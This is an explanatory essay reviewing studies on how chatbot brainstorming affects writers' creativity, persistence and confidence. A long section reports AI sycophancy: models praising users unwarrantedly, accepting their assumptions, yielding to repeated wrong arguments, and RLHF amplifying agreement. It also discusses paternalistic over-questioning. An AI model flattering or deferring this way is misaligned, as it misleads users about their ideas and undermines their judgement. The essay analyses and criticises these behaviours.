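In the first experiment, 460 people had two minutes per object to think of uses for three everyday objects, such as a shoe or a tire. Five seconds after each object appeared, one group saw seven uses generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, another saw seven strategies for finding uses, and the rest saw nothing. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute as a distraction and thought of uses for a final object without help. On that object, the people who had seen strategies had less original and less varied ideas than those who had seen nothing. The people who had seen GPT-4o's uses did not differ reliably from either group.

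The second experiment tested convergent thinking, with 640 people solving word puzzles. Each puzzle gives three words, such as "shelf", "log" and "worm", and asks for one that goes with all of them ("book"). Some people saw GPT-4o's answer, while others saw words associated with each of the three and were encouraged to find the connection themselves. On two later puzzles without help, the people who had seen associated words got about 11 percentage points fewer right than people who had worked without AI throughout. Those who had seen answers showed no reliable loss. The published margin of error for the 11-point gap (3 to 19 points) is probably too narrow, because the analysis appears to treat each person's two answers as if they came from two people.

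Kumar and colleagues describe both kinds of guidance as coaching, but neither elicited people's own ideas. Nobody asked them questions, and the strategies were the same whatever ideas they had. The strategies also came before people had time to think and took up some of their two minutes. The researchers acknowledge that the guidance was wordy and may have tired people, and that a real conversation might work differently. In Wong and Qiu's study, by contrast, the think-first students got help with ideas they already had, which may be why the guidance benefited them.

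For the woman with the repair shop, the equivalent of the strategy list would be a chatbot giving her "seven ways to structure a personal essay" before she had thought about a single radio. Asking her why her chemistry teacher never collected his radio is quite different. Neither study tested a chatbot that only asks questions, so we can only guess how such questions affect the way people write later without the chatbot.

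### Giving up sooner

The clearest evidence of harm comes from arithmetic. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems. About half, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the result. After twelve problems, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more alone. Those who had lost the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 73% and 11% for people who had never had it.

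Some of this gap may have come from how the researchers decided whom to exclude. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could solve three without knowing how to do fractions. So they repeated the experiment with 667 people and used a short test beforehand to decide whom to drop. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In a third experiment, people also did worse at reading comprehension after losing the AI.

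In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. The way people used the AI may not explain this difference. Those who had it but didn't use it solved 89%, more than the group without AI, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. The same may be true of those who asked for hints. All the groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems and may have missed differences between them.

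Liu, Christian and colleagues think AI makes people expect immediate answers, so they lose patience with difficulty. This would be bad for a writer, who often has to spend days on an idea that isn't working. But the participants got the same pay whether or not they tried, and some may have been annoyed at losing a useful tool without explanation. Skipping a fraction problem in an online study is also much easier than abandoning an essay promised to an editor.

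### Essays written under an EEG cap

The best-known study of this subject, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), divided 54 people into three equal groups, which wrote with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without any tools. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the participants were students at universities around Boston and had 20 minutes to answer questions such as "should we always think before we speak?" Each wrote three essays in separate sessions, wearing a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity as an electroencephalogram (EEG).

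The researchers used the recordings to estimate connectivity, or how strongly activity in different parts of the brain was linked. Connectivity was strongest in people without tools, weaker in those with a search engine and weakest in those with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes after finishing, though it is hard to quote a sentence someone else wrote.

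Only the fourth session tested what people could do afterwards. Eighteen participants swapped conditions, so that former ChatGPT users wrote without tools and people who had worked without tools used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users had weaker brain connectivity than people who had worked without tools from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues call the suspected harm "cognitive debt".

The comparison isn't fair, however, because everyone in the fourth session was returning to a topic they had already written about. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that this could explain the result, since rewriting an essay may draw on different mental resources from writing a new one. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed some people who had always worked without tools to do so again on an old topic. The people who switched to ChatGPT in the fourth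 session showed stronger connectivity and better recall, but they were also returning to old topics, so this is weak evidence for thinking first and using ChatGPT later.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, raise several other problems. They calculate that the study needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The usual standard is 80%, but 18 people in two groups would be too few by either standard. The original paper also contradicts itself about whether, in the fourth session, former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more or less accurately than people who had switched to ChatGPT. The original researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without making clear how they corrected for so many.

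Stanković and colleagues also point out that people who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who used no tools. If relying on any outside tool built up cognitive debt, the search-engine users should have done worse. Evangelista (2026) argues in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?* that the study's problems are epistemological as well as technical. Kosmyna has been more careful than many people who shared the study online. She told Scientific American that more brain connectivity isn't necessarily better, because it can also mean someone is thinking inefficiently or feels overwhelmed.

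The study is also about writing essays with AI rather than brainstorming as such. The project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, lists as a limitation that the study didn't separate finding ideas from writing. Someone who asked for three angles and then wrote every sentence herself would have counted as a ChatGPT user, as would someone who pasted in a whole essay. The researchers also call for longer studies of how such tools affect memory, creativity and writing fluency.

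### Confidence and enjoyment

People also give up writing because they think they are bad at it or no longer enjoy it, and a chatbot could affect their confidence or enjoyment without changing their ability.

Kumar and colleagues asked participants, before and after the tasks, what percentage of people they thought they were more creative than. The estimates fell in every group, even among people who had never seen AI output, so the tasks must have been discouraging. But in the word-puzzle experiment, they fell more than twice as far among people who had received associated words from the AI as among people without AI. Those who had received the words also found the final puzzles harder. In Qin and colleagues' study, the group that used AI first also lost confidence.

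*Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), by contrast, reports that undergraduates who used AI writing platforms, such as Sudowrite, gained more confidence in their writing than students who used traditional digital storytelling tools. Perhaps people judge themselves by the work in front of them, so a student with a finished story has more reason to feel capable than someone stuck on a word puzzle. But a student could be confident about writing with Sudowrite and still dread writing without it, so a questionnaire needs separate questions about each.

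*If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?* (Mei, Brewis and colleagues, 2025) compared 225 university students who did a creative writing task with or without ChatGPT. ChatGPT made the students' work more creative and the task easier, especially for those who weren't native speakers of English, but the students who used it valued and enjoyed the task less. The study covered only one task and didn't directly measure later ability. Still, a student who enjoys writing less will probably write less, and over ten years that could do more harm than any loss of skill in an afternoon.

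### Ten rounds of the same work

Rice Business Wisdom's *What’s the Secret to Continuous Creativity With Gen AI?* describes research by Jing Zhou, Yingyue Luna Luan and Yeun Joon Kim in which people proposed solutions to social and environmental problems in ten consecutive rounds, either alone or with a chatbot. The chatbot users had better ideas at first but didn't improve, while the people working alone improved and had caught up by the seventh round.

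The chatbot users had their chatbot in every round, so their scores measure what person and chatbot produced together and don't show whether only the other group was practising. The chatbot users may also have started near the highest scores the judges were likely to give, with little room to improve. An eleventh round without the chatbot would have shown whether they had learned less.

The researchers found that most people used the chatbot to get more ideas and did little to develop them. Joint creativity improved when people did more "idea co-development", in which the person and chatbot criticise each other's suggestions, combine them, add constraints such as a budget, and revise one idea until it works. Without instruction, people did less of this in later rounds. In a final experiment, people who had been taught the method improved from task to task, while those who hadn't did not.

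For our writer, co-development might mean telling the chatbot her theory about the chemistry teacher, asking what is wrong with it, and rewriting it based on the answer. Wong and Qiu's think-first students did something close to this. One study measured work done with the chatbot and the other measured work done after it, but both support much the same habit.

### From ten minutes to ten years

Kumar and colleagues' results may not generalise to professional writers. Their participants spent six minutes finding uses for objects before the final test, while a professional essayist may have spent twenty years finding subjects.

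A short experiment can pick up tiredness or irritation that will be gone by the next morning. It can also miss a loss that is too small to detect after one session but builds up over hundreds. Suppose each session with a chatbot lowers a writer's unaided score by *ℓ* points, and a share *r* of any existing loss is still there when the next session begins. After many sessions, the total loss approaches

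*L* = *ℓ* / (1 − *r*)

In the second fractions experiment, the gap was 6 points, which can serve as *ℓ*. If the loss disappears between sessions, *r* is 0 and the total never exceeds 6. If half the loss remains, the total approaches 12, and if nine-tenths remains, it approaches 60. The fractions experiments estimate *ℓ* but not *r*. The week-long study comes closest to measuring *r*, because it tested people a day and a month after they last used ChatGPT. It found no loss of novelty at either point. Benefits could build up in the same way, so a writer who always thinks first might pull further ahead each year.

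The tasks also leave out most of what a writer practises. Listing uses for a shoe doesn't require her to draw on her memories or notice that her second paragraph contradicts her first. If Galbraith is right that writers discover much of what they think while drafting, these tasks don't exercise that ability and can't show that it has weakened.

Experience probably matters as well. A writer who learned to find her own subjects long before ChatGPT may keep the skill even if she rarely uses it, but a student who has always asked a chatbot for ten angles may never acquire it. Experiments that compare people before and after a single session can't detect the student's problem, because someone who never had the skill would show no decline.

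Records of what students do outside experiments cover longer periods, so they can reveal slow losses that a ten-minute experiment would miss. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on how much thinking they hand to AI, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time studying the kinds of problems that AI could do for them, and later supervised tests showed a lasting decline in what they remembered. But nobody assigned these students to use ChatGPT, and other things in education changed over the same decade. Getting a chatbot to finish one's homework is also very different from brainstorming with it.

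### What a long trial would have to measure

Researchers would have to follow working writers for a year or more to learn what brainstorming with a chatbot does to them. The experiment at a Chinese consulting firm did study employees at work, but according to Tulane's Freeman School, it covered a regular working week, and the employees with ChatGPT still had it when others judged their creativity.

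In a longer trial, every writer would first write a piece without AI. The researchers would then randomly assign them to find ideas without a chatbot, to use one freely, to write down their own ideas before consulting one, or to use one that only asks questions. Every three months, all of them would get an unfamiliar subject and a few days to write about it unaided. They would know the date in advance, so that surprise at losing the tool wouldn't affect the results. The researchers would need to measure:

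- how good and how original the writer's main idea is, in the opinion of editors who don't know which group she is in
- whether she can pick out the best of her own ideas, which having ChatGPT did not help students to do in the week-long study
- how long she keeps working on an idea that isn't going well
- how much the pieces within each group resemble one another
- how good she expects the piece to be, compared with the editors' opinion
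- how much she has written during the year, and whether she still enjoys it

Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs roughly

*n* = 16 / *d*²

people. That comes to about 90 for an effect as large as the one in the first fractions experiment (0.42), but about 440 for the effect in the second (0.19). The piece written at the start would help, because it lets researchers allow for how good each writer already was. If scores on the first and last pieces had a correlation of 0.7, they would need only about half as many people, or roughly 225 per group. Four groups would still take 900 writers.

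Persuading writers to stay in their groups may be harder than recruiting them. Most of the writing professionals in Bernoff's survey already used AI, and few would give it up for a year for a study. Researchers could drop the group without a chatbot and compare only the ways of using one. They could then no longer tell whether chatbots weaken writers, but they could find out whether writers who think first, or who answer the chatbot's questions, are better able to work alone afterwards than those who ask it for ten angles.

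## Whether the chatbot challenges a writer or agrees

Socrates tested every definition Theaetetus offered and found fault with all of them. People who recommend talking an idea through with a chatbot tend to assume it will do some of this testing, and the co-development method depends on that testing. If the chatbot calls every theory promising, the writer revises nothing and feels more confident.

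Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise its user more than is warranted. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives an example of its crudest form, flattery. A user told Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, that they wanted to write a paper on sycophantic AI and belief, and it replied, "This is a strong, timely, and high-impact research topic." The praise may be deserved, but the model based it on a single sentence about the topic.

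A fluent reply can do a writer more harm than a compliment. Suppose she types something vague about radios and guilt and gets back four tidy, logically ordered paragraphs that support her assumption without questioning it. Because the conclusion was hers, she can easily mistake the clarity for hers too, and stop before she has worked out whether she believes it.

### How training rewards agreement

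Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which in its standard form has three steps:

1. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one.
2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score *r*. It treats the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B as 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ)).
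3. The developers adjust the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring replies more often.

A chatbot's tendency to agree with a writer begins with the people who rate its replies. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that a question like "which response is better?" reduces everything a person cares about to a single choice, and that replies which agree with the user tend to look better. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in existing ratings that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. A reward model trained on such ratings can learn to reward agreement itself.

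Training on those scores can strengthen the habit, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains. Whether agreement grows depends on how closely it goes with reward in the replies the model already produces. If each reply either agrees or doesn't, a little training changes the share of agreeing replies by roughly

*k* × *p*(1 − *p*) × *g*

where *p* is the share at the start, *g* is the average extra reward for agreeing, and *k* is how hard the training pushes. With *p* at 0.5, *g* at 0.4 and *k* at 1, agreement rises from 50% of replies to about 60%. None of the raters has to want a flatterer for this to happen.

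Brainstorming is probably more exposed to this than arithmetic, because a rater can check a sum but can't tell in a minute whether a half-formed idea will support an essay. The rater can, however, see at once whether the reply is warm and well organised.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that had made the chatbot, in the company's words, "overly flattering or agreeable", as Peters reports for The Verge in *OpenAI says its GPT-4o update could be ‘uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress’*. By its own account, OpenAI had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

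*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* concludes that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. That may be true, but developers can also train on other things, and even a short written instruction makes a large difference.

### How much a recent model agrees

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured that difference on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They tested it with no special instructions, with an "objective" instruction, and in two deliberately sycophantic versions. The objective instruction was to put accuracy before agreement, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason.

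| What Naveed and Fain measured | Default | Objective |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Gives the answer the user favours on disputed research questions (50% is neutral) | 71.7% | 54.8% |
| Validates the user in social situations | 78.4% | 50.1% |
| Accepts the user's assumptions without question | 50.5% | 20.3% |
| Clears both people in the same quarrel, depending on who is asking | 24.6% | 19.4% |
| Has the right answer after a user repeatedly argues for a wrong one | 59.6% | 81.9% |

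On ordinary exam questions, where the user didn't favor any answer, the default version scored 54.3% and the objective version 53.0%. So the default version was about as accurate without a user's influence, but it deferred to users more readily.

The row about assumptions matters most for a writer. The default model accepted the user's framing in half of its replies, and a model that does this can turn a vague idea about guilt into an argument about guilt without questioning the idea. However, the test used requests for advice and statements of opinion rather than essay ideas.

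In a test closer to a writer's situation, Naveed and Fain had the model comment on arguments, poems and mathematical work, with and without a remark from the user. When the user said "I really like" the work, the default model's comments became more positive in 94.7% of the cases where GPT-4o, acting as judge, detected a difference. When the user said "I really dislike" it, they became more positive in only 2.2% and harsher in nearly all the others. A writer who apologises for a good idea may therefore be told it is weak and drop it. Users who claimed to have written the work also got more positive comments (79.5%), while saying they had not written it made little difference (45.6%). It is sensible for a writer to show the chatbot an idea without saying whose it is or what she thinks of it.

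These figures describe one small model, and OpenAI has since released larger ones. They also depend heavily on another model's judgement of what counts as validation.

### What agreement does to confidence

Batista and Griffiths explain how an agreeable chatbot could mislead even a perfectly rational person. Someone who learns from evidence should update her belief in a hypothesis *h* after seeing data *d* by Bayes' rule:

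*p*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*)

A writer can use data to test her hypothesis if the data come from the world. If the chatbot picks examples because they fit her hypothesis, they don't help her judge whether it is true, but she still counts them as evidence.

Suppose the woman with the repair shop thinks guilt and forgetfulness are equally likely to explain the uncollected radios. She mentions guilt, and the chatbot offers three stories about guilty customers, each twice as likely to come up if guilt is the real explanation. Her odds go from 1:1 to 8:1, so she is now 89% sure the explanation is guilt. If she had mentioned forgetfulness instead, she could have ended up 89% sure of that.

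To test the theory, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 then showed them another three numbers, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Most people think of something narrower, such as "goes up by two", which 8, 10, 12 would seem to confirm.

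| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Showed numbers that broke the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the person's thinking | 11.8% | – |
| Showed numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no instruction about which numbers to show | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default GPT-5.1 did about as badly as those who used the version told to confirm their guesses. They became slightly more confident, and about 94% of them were wrong. People who used the version that flattered them did no worse than default users, so the chatbot's choice of examples seems to have done more harm in this task than praise did. Writers who ignore a chatbot's compliments may therefore still be misled by the examples it gives them.

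Random numbers helped more than contradiction did. One of the contradicting sequences, 2, 8, 14, breaks the guess "goes up by two" but still goes up, so people who saw it may not have questioned their other assumptions. Doubt was often not enough to find the rule, since seven in ten of the people who saw random numbers lost a great deal of confidence and still missed it. The benefit of contradiction over the default is uncertain, because it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test.

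Unlike this puzzle, an essay has no hidden rule. Batista and Griffiths accept that in creative work, going along with the user's idea is often right. A novelist who makes a watchmaker the culprit doesn't need evidence that watchmakers are seldom guilty. The case of the woman with the repair shop falls somewhere between the puzzle and the novel, because she is making a claim about real customers.

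Other experiments found similar effects in conversations about people's own lives and opinions. Cheng and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot about personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Sycophantic replies raised people's belief that they were in the right by about one point on the rating scale and made them less willing to repair the relationship. People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Batista and Griffiths cite work by Steve Rathje and others in which short conversations with an agreeable model left people more certain of their opinions and more inclined to think they were smarter than average.

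Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, offer the best reason to worry less about chatbots agreeing with writers. They gave AI advice to 1,500 people facing 30 kinds of decision. The advice leaned towards what each person already favoured, yet it brought people with opposing preferences closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann think people used the information in the advice and, on average, allowed for the flattery. That may be harder with an essay idea. Advice about a decision usually contains facts that are useful whatever the tone, but a chatbot has few facts to offer for an essay about, say, a repair shop it has never seen.

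### People like the critic less

Naveed and Fain also tested their versions on people. In one study, 200 participants discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. They were less satisfied with the objective version than with the default (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and trusted it less. They also found it less respectful than any other version, even though it had been instructed to be respectful.

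People's confidence fell more often in discussions with the objective version (13.9%) than in those with the default (3.6%), but the evidence for a difference across all four versions became borderline after correcting for the number of tests. About the same number of people changed their opinion with each version.

In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after getting feedback. People who used the objective version of the chatbot added about 15 words to each email, and those who used the default version added about 9. A grading model scored the final emails, and there was no detectable difference in quality. This is some evidence against the idea that a stricter chatbot produces better writing, but the task tested feedback on wording and completeness. A critic is more useful when the idea itself is in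 doubt, and a complaint about headphones has no thesis to dispute.

Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it, because their instructions changed both. A friendlier critic would solve the problem if people disliked only the way it was expressed, but if they disliked being disagreed with, a company that trains its chatbot on user ratings will keep making it more agreeable.

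### What the developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both documents oppose sycophancy. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude should avoid flattering people or encouraging them to rely on it when that isn't in their interest. They consider reliance acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" that reliance. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and Claude should just write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities.

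In February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec already called for a "firm sounding board", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. The current edition, published on 29 October 2026, is organised around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people need it most. The model should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. It can raise these, but it must leave the decision to the user.

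Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that its models always behave as it intends. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

A model that followed these documents perfectly would still usually answer a writer before asking her anything. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Mowshowitz, lists the February 2025 Model Spec's advice to ask clarifying questions as a guideline, ranked below the rule against sycophancy. Both companies' advice is meant for unclear requests. But a writer who asks for ten angles on a repair shop has made a clear request, even if her idea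 is still unclear, so the chatbot has no reason to hold back the angles.

She can change this by saying what she wants. If she writes, "I'm trying to find out what I think about this, so don't give me ideas yet," the constitution's exception for people who want to build their own abilities arguably applies. OpenAI would also want the chatbot to follow her instruction.

In 2025 OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT and Anthropic a learning mode for Claude, both of which use questions and hints to lead students towards an answer. These modes suit coursework, where the answer is roughly known in advance. When a writer starts an essay about a wall of radios, nobody knows yet where it should end up, and leading questions could steer her towards the essay most people would write.

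OpenAI's *Use ChatGPT Voice to Think Through Academic Work* (2026) recommends voice for problems that are still messy. It gives a prompt that has ChatGPT wait until the speaker has finished, then summarise the issue in one sentence, pick out the top two or three decisions, and suggest the next step. This leaves most of the convergent thinking to ChatGPT. The guide includes a request for clarifying questions, one at a time, only among its optional follow-ups.

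### One thesis, three assistants

The replies in this illustration are invented, and real models' replies would vary. The woman with the repair shop types the same half-formed thesis each time, that people pay for repairs to stop feeling guilty and don't need the item back once they have paid.

A default assistant calls the idea rich and names it "the economy of absolution". It proposes a four-part essay that treats the broken radio as a reproach, the payment as penance, and the wall as a museum of forgiven objects, then ends with throwaway culture. It offers to write the opening. The writer is delighted because the response sounds like what she meant.

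She tells another assistant to ask one question at a time and withhold ideas. It asks when the customers pay. She remembers that the owner takes the money on collection, so nobody whose radio is still on the wall has paid. Her thesis fails, and she has to find out what the customers got from the shop if it wasn't the relief of paying. After a while she types that leaving the radio with someone competent may have been enough.

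She tells a third assistant to argue the other side. It replies that people forget, move house and die, that a few dozen abandoned radios are weak evidence about thousands of customers, and that guilt ought to bring people back. She can answer the point about forgetting, because the owner rings everyone twice, but not the one about numbers, so she narrows her claim. The objection about guilt makes her wonder whether people stay away because they are ashamed of having waited so long, an idea that is partly the assistant's.

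The default assistant built four sections on a mistake about when people pay. It might have caught the mistake if she had asked what the thesis assumes. The questioner could also have missed it. "When did you first connect repairs with guilt?" is also a single question that offers no new idea, but it doesn't test the assumption about when people pay.

An assistant asked to argue the other side will object even to a sound thesis, so its objections don't show that the writer's thesis is weak, and she has to judge each one. Claude can play this part without breaking its honesty rules because Anthropic counts playing devil's advocate as a "performative assertion" rather than a lie, as Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

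### Tested instructions and untested advice

Researchers have tried several ways of changing the assistant's role, though seldom on people looking for something to write about.

| Instruction to the assistant | Where it comes from | What a writer still can't learn from it |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | Tested by Naveed and Fain | Whether it improves the idea behind an essay |
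| Show me cases that contradict my guess | Tested by Batista and Griffiths | Whether it helps where no answer is right |
| Take the side I reject | Used in the Columbia debates with CAiSEY | Whether a partner who agreed would have done as well |
| Give me facts and analogies, and ask what they suggest | Tested by Maier and colleagues | Whether the questions would work alone |
| Ask one question at a time and offer no ideas | Advice from Mastykarz; OpenAI suggests the questions | Whether it works at all |
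| Review my text in the role of a critical reader | Advice from Requarth | Whether it finds the faults that matter |

Requarth's column *AI: From bench to bot* recommends having ChatGPT review one's own grant proposals to find weak spots. It also includes a warning that AI can bias people's reasoning without their noticing, even when they are watching for it. A writer who uses ChatGPT as a critic may be especially off guard, since she will feel that she has already dealt with the problem.

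Telling the chatbot to ask questions and offer no ideas best fits the argument that talking helps a writer think, but this instruction is among the least tested. A writer can try it with little effort and easily drop it.

### When questions get in the way

A chatbot can also ask too many questions. A columnist an hour from her deadline may have already done her thinking and want ten angles to check against her own. If the chatbot responds by asking what the subject means to her, it treats her as needing an exercise she didn't ask for. Askell and colleagues call paternalism disrespectful and say that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. The Model Spec similarly warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants.

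Others reply that a request shows only what a writer wants at that moment. Askell and colleagues also write that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests but harms their long-term ones. A student who asks for ten angles every week for three years may regret the habit, even if no single request looked like a mistake.

But the chatbot can't distinguish the columnist from the student when both type the same words, and a rule that makes both answer questions first will insult the columnist to help the student. It is better to answer by default and make the questioning easy to choose, perhaps by adding one question after the answer. This gives up some protection for the student, who will probably read the angles and skip the question. A teacher who knows the student has far more justification for insisting on the questions than a chatbot with only one message to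 go on.

A writer who has chosen to have the chatbot question her should be able to stop the questions. If she has typed "I don't know" three times, she needs some material. If she asks whether her thesis holds, and the chatbot can see that nobody on the wall has paid, it should tell her so.
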